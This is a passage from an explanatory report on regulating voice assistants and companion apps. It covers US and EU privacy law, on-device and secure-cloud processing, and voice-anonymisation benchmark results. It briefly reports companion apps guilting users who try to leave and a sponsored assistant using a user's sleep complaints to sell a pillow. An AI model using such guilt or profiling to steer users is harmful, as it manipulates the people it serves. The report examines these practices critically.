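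As passed in 2025, neither law prohibits companion apps from pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye, a tactic researchers have recorded. An app can tell a user that it is software and still make them feel guilty for leaving.

The California law exempts voice-activated speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce replies likely to elicit an emotional response. The old Alexa, with its timers and weather forecasts, clearly qualified. Alexa+ remembers past conversations and can sound sympathetic, so it is much less certain to be exempt.

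### Disclosed profiling by a persuasive assistant

Suppose the woman who wakes at three sets up her own account. She asks the speaker why she sleeps badly, and the company keeps the question, as it said it would in its privacy notice. The next evening, the assistant recommends a pillow, says that the maker sponsored the recommendation, and mentions that she has been sleeping badly.

Most of the American laws described here would not stop this. She spoke to the device deliberately, so there was no secret recording. She is an adult, and the company did not need her voiceprint. The privacy notice and the spoken label make deception hard to prove. California lets people stop a company from sharing their data for advertising elsewhere, but a company that runs both the speaker and the shop may not need to share anything.

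Some laws come closer to covering this use of voice data. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires separate consent to collect health information beyond what a requested service needs, and a question about insomnia might count as health information. In Europe, advertising profiles need consent under the EDPB's guidelines, and the GDPR has stricter rules for health data. The FTC could also call the practice unfair, but it would have to show that the injury is substantial, that people can't reasonably avoid it, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Small losses to a large number of people can count as substantial injury, so this test could in principle cover sales tactics that fall below the AI Act's threshold. A company would answer that customers can avoid the injury by switching personalisation off.

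The case for a legal rule is stronger when the assistant is giving advice, because the woman can't tell whether it would have recommended the same pillow without the sponsor's money or the data about her poor sleep. Two arguments against a rule are that she may be pleased to hear about the pillow, and that experiments have found personal data adds little to an AI system's persuasiveness.

A 2025 Utah law requires chatbots that offer mental health support to label advertisements clearly, and bars their makers from using what someone has told the chatbot to decide which products to advertise or how to present them. The law doesn't cover general assistants such as Alexa. If a state applied the same rules to them, a company could still answer a question about insomnia and advertise pillows, but it could not use the question to choose the advertisement.

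## Which technical measures reduce what can be collected or inferred?

A law like Utah's works only if companies obey it, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do. Technical measures can make some uses of household speech impossible or much harder. Measures that act early prevent the most, because a company can't analyse a recording its device never made.

### At the microphone

The simplest measure is a switch that cuts power to the microphone. While the microphone is off, the device can't record by accident, whatever its software does. A mute button that works only through software gives less protection, because a bug or an update could undo it. But a muted speaker can't detect its wake word, and people have to remember to mute it. Most respondents in the Norwegian survey never switched their speakers off, even during sensitive conversations.

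Better wake-word detection requires no effort from the household. Makers could move the second check from the cloud to the device, so that recordings it rejects never leave the house. Judging by the German tests, this should prevent about half of accidental uploads, though it might need a faster chip. It would not affect deliberate requests, which are what researchers have linked to interest labels.

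A recording light gives people the chance to stop talking or object, but it doesn't prevent collection or inference by itself. It works better on a device that sits on a kitchen counter than on one worn on the wrist, and it can't show what the company will do with the recording.

### On the device, or as text

If a speaker can carry out a request itself, the recording doesn't have to leave the house. This is practical for timers and lights, and some Echos did it until Amazon withdrew the option. The models behind the newest assistants are far too big to run on a speaker. The Next Web reports that Apple rebuilt Siri on a custom Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at one byte each, they would fill 1.2 terabytes, more than half a million times the size of the Echo's wake-word model.

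Apple keeps simple requests on the device and sends harder ones to its own servers or to Google's data centres. In a joint statement with Apple, Google (2026) said that Apple had found Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its models. This is a reasonable argument for sending harder requests to the cloud.

With local processing, the company can still learn about the household. A device could work out that someone sleeps badly and send the company only that conclusion. A request to buy something also has to leave the device to reach a shop.

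Sending text instead of audio removes the speaker's tone and any background voices, but the text still reveals the speaker's interests, as the experiments with Alexa shopping lists showed. It also reveals any feelings the speaker puts into words, such as "I'm exhausted".

### In a secure cloud

A secure cloud tries to give remote servers some of the advantages of local processing. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for its version:

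- "Stateless computation" means that a server uses a request only to answer it and then discards it.
- "Enforceable guarantees" means that the technology enforces the rules, so customers don't have to rely on a policy.
- "No privileged runtime access" means that Apple's staff have no special way into a running server.
- "Non-targetability" means that an attacker can't go after one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
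- "Verifiable transparency" means that outsiders can check which software the servers run.

In 2026 Apple extended this system to Google's data centres for the most demanding tasks. Apple controls the software there and keeps a permanent record of the hardware. It promised to publish the software for inspection and give security researchers access to live servers. The protections were still incomplete when the summer preview began.

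This design should protect people against hackers, curious employees and the owner of the data centre. But like Bee's encrypted system, it doesn't determine what the software may pass on. A program could meet all five requirements and still send the word "pillow" to a shop at the customer's request.

### Disguising the voice

Voice anonymisation makes a recording sound like somebody else while keeping the words. Researchers have compared methods since 2020 in a public competition, the VoicePrivacy Challenge. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2024 round, in which 13 teams submitted 36 systems.

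Most of these systems use voice conversion. The software separates a recording into numbers that represent the speech sounds, the pitch and the speaker's identity. It replaces the identity numbers (the speaker embedding) with those of another speaker, real or invented, then turns the numbers back into sound. The separation is imperfect because pitch and pronunciation also carry traces of the speaker. Some systems therefore round the speech-sound numbers to a limited set of codes, which removes some of those traces but can also remove emotion.

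Other systems transcribe the speech and have a synthetic voice read the text aloud. The simplest version keeps none of the original sound, so it removes the speaker's tone as well as their identity.

A filter can also remove emotion from speech while keeping the speaker identifiable. Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2019), in *Emotionless*, placed one between the user and the cloud and reported that it cut the identification of emotions by about 96%. *Emotion Filtering at the Edge* (2019) describes a filter for low-cost home devices that replaces emotional features with neutral ones and has little effect on speech recognition or speaker identification. Newer speech synthesisers can also remove emotion when instructed to. In *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026), researchers used one to clone each speaker's voice and repeat the same words without the emotion. Such a filter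 could let Alexa recognise who is speaking but not how they feel.

### Three measures and a trade-off

The competition measures privacy by the error rate of an attacker's speaker-verification software. The attacker has samples of a person's voice and a copy of the anonymisation system, and trains the software to decide whether an anonymised clip comes from that person. The software scores each comparison for similarity and accepts those above a threshold. The organisers set the threshold where the software misses true matches as often as it accepts false ones, and the error rate at that point is called the equal error rate, or EER. An EER of 0% means the attacker is always right, and 50% means the attacker is guessing.

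Word error rate, or WER, measures how well the words survive:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words that speech-recognition software substitutes, deletes and inserts, and N is the number of words the person said. If someone says "why do I keep waking at three" and the software transcribes "waking" as "walking", the WER is one in seven, or 14%.

The third measure is the accuracy of emotion recognition, averaged over neutral, sad, angry and happy speech. Guessing would score 25%.

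| 2024 system | Speaker error (EER) | Word error | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original recordings) | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Voice conversion that also copies emotion | 34.5% | 2.37% | 61% |
| Random mix of conversion and synthetic reading | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcript read by a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.75% | 31% |

Better privacy came with some loss of accuracy in the words and a large loss of emotion. *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (2024) offers an explanation, finding that emotion-recognition and speaker-recognition software rely on overlapping features of speech.

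The competition treats lost emotion as a failure, partly because call centres want to analyse it, but a family hiding its moods from a seller would want the emotion removed. For that family, the synthetic reading is best on both measures and adds about two wrong words in every hundred. The organisers' emotion software was trained on ordinary speech, so a company that trained its own on converted speech could perhaps recover more. It could still recover only what the words reveal from a synthetic reading of a transcript.

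The mixed system's average can also hide weaker protection for some recordings. The system used voice conversion alone for about 40% of them, and that kind of conversion typically leaves speaker recognition with an error rate of no more than 10%.

### Stronger attackers and revealing words

The 2024 scores overstated the protection these systems give. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the organisers invited researchers to attack seven of the systems, the best attacks cut the speaker error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points. The rate stayed above 25% for the best systems, which is still moderate protection.

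*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) introduces a stronger standard attacker, trained on about 9,000 hours of converted speech. One of the organisers' own systems scored about 34% in 2024 and 21% under the new test, but the test now also compares women's voices with men's, which may account for some of the drop. The plan also covers other languages, including German, where the system that best hid the speaker raised the word error rate from 6% to 31%, which would make a voice assistant close to useless.

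Another problem is that the test recordings are of people reading audiobooks. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) shows that software can partly identify the readers from the books. An attacker using only the sequence of speech sounds, with no information about the voice, reached a speaker error of about 32% on synthetic readings. Some of what appears to be leaked voice information may therefore come from the wording of the book.

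People's choice of words can also identify them, even when their voices are disguised. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, replaced the voices in recorded phone calls with synthetic ones, then tried to identify the speakers from their vocabulary and phrasing. They compared calls by the same person on different topics with calls by different people on the same topic, so that the topic couldn't reveal who was speaking. The attack worked, and it improved with more speech from each person, which matters for smart speakers because they collect a household's phrases for years.

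Having a language model paraphrase the transcripts reduced the attack's accuracy to roughly chance. A small model that can run locally did this almost as well as GPT-5, and running it locally avoids the new privacy risk of sending transcripts to an outside company. But paraphrasing loses some of the meaning, and it doesn't hide the topic, since a paraphrase of "I need a firmer pillow" is still about a pillow.

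### Doing it live

To disguise a conversation, a voice assistant has to work on the speech as it arrives. Three systems from 2026 do this. *StreamVoiceAnon+* (Kuzmin, Lee and Chng, 2026) and *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) use voice conversion, while *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak, 2026) uses transcription and a synthetic voice.

| Live system | Delay | Speaker error | Word error | Emotion accuracy |
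|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzmin and colleagues | 0.18 seconds | 18% | 5.8% | 49% |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.5 seconds | 32% | 4.3% | 44% |
| Kacprzak and colleagues | 0.72 seconds | 44–48% | 11.4% | 29% |

The speaker errors for the first two teams were measured against the 2024 attacker. Kuzmin and colleagues report a headline figure of 49%, but against an attacker not trained on anonymised speech. The error for Kim and colleagues' system drops to 18% against the 2026 attacker. The third team used a different test, so its figure isn't strictly comparable.

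Live voice anonymisation systems can distort feelings as well as hide them. An earlier version of StreamVoiceAnon+ tended to make everyone sound happy. Emotion software recognised 82% of the happy clips it produced but only 8% of the sad ones.

Kacprzak and colleagues also tried to detect personal details such as names, places and dates so that the system could remove them. On dialogue transcripts, one of their best detectors found only about 59% of these details.

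The anonymisers ran on powerful graphics processors, which a kitchen speaker doesn't have. Running them in the company's cloud would defeat much of their purpose, because the company would already have the original voice.

Disguising the owner's voice doesn't hide whose home assistant a request came from, because the request arrives with the owner's account attached. Anonymisation does more for guests and others who haven't registered, because the company then couldn't easily recognise their voices elsewhere. But it also stops Alexa from telling family members apart.

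### Separating the assistant from the advertising

A company can still limit how it uses transcripts after it has collected them. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, states that Apple doesn't sell Siri transcripts or use them to build a marketing profile. Apple keeps transcripts for up to two years, and longer for a small sample that people have reviewed. It stores them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to the customer's account.

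The changing identifier helps enforce this promise, because an advertising system can't easily build a profile from requests it can't link. Some requests could still be traced to a person, since a transcript may contain a name and people have recognisable ways of speaking. The changing identifier may also make deletion harder. Apple explains how to delete the transcripts on a device, but it would presumably struggle to find one customer's transcripts on its servers.

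The Next Web reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said the rebuilt Siri never stores requests. This claim goes further than the February terms. Apple may have changed its practice, or Federighi may have been describing only the secure cloud.

Separation costs Apple relatively little because it earns most of its money from selling devices. Amazon, which sells advertising in Alexa+ conversations, would give up more, though nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much.

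| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone switch | All recording while off | Everything said while it is on | No voice control while off |
| Second wake-word check on the device | Perhaps half of accidental uploads | Deliberate requests | A faster chip |
| Local processing | Recordings leaving the house | Any results the device sends | A less capable assistant |
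| Text instead of audio | Analysis of tone and voice | Interests and style of speech | No response to tone |
| Secure cloud | Staff and hackers reading requests | Whatever the software passes on | Expensive engineering |
| Voice anonymisation | Some recognition of voices and moods | The words and the account | Errors, delay and no voice ID |
| Separate advertising data | Requests shaping advertisements | Use by the assistant itself | Advertising revenue |

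### After someone opts in

Suppose someone buys a recorder and asks it to recommend products based on her conversations. Text transcripts, secure clouds and voice anonymisation can't hide her interests from the shop without defeating the purpose, but they can still stop the company from learning more than it needs to make the recommendations.

The most useful measure would be to identify the product on the user's own device. If a woman says she wants a new mattress because her husband's snoring kept her awake half the night, her phone could pick out "new mattress", ask her to approve it and send only those words. The shop would learn that she wants a mattress, but not that she slept badly or that she blames her husband's snoring. This may be feasible, since a small local model has succeeded at paraphrasing, but picking out products is a different task and the model would sometimes choose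 badly.

Separating the data would still help, because agreeing to recommendations from a shop isn't the same as agreeing to let mattress makers target her. The company could also delete its record of her interest after a month, or as soon as she buys something. It would lose little by doing so, since few people need a second mattress.

Her husband hasn't opted in. A switch and a visible light would help him if she used the switch and he noticed the light. The recorder could also transcribe only her voice, but it would still have to analyse his and would make mistakes.

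Outside auditors could check whether the company keeps to these limits. Inspecting the software on a secure server would show what it sends to the shop, but auditors would also need access to the advertising system to see what the shop does next. With that access, they could run a persona experiment on opted-in recorders.
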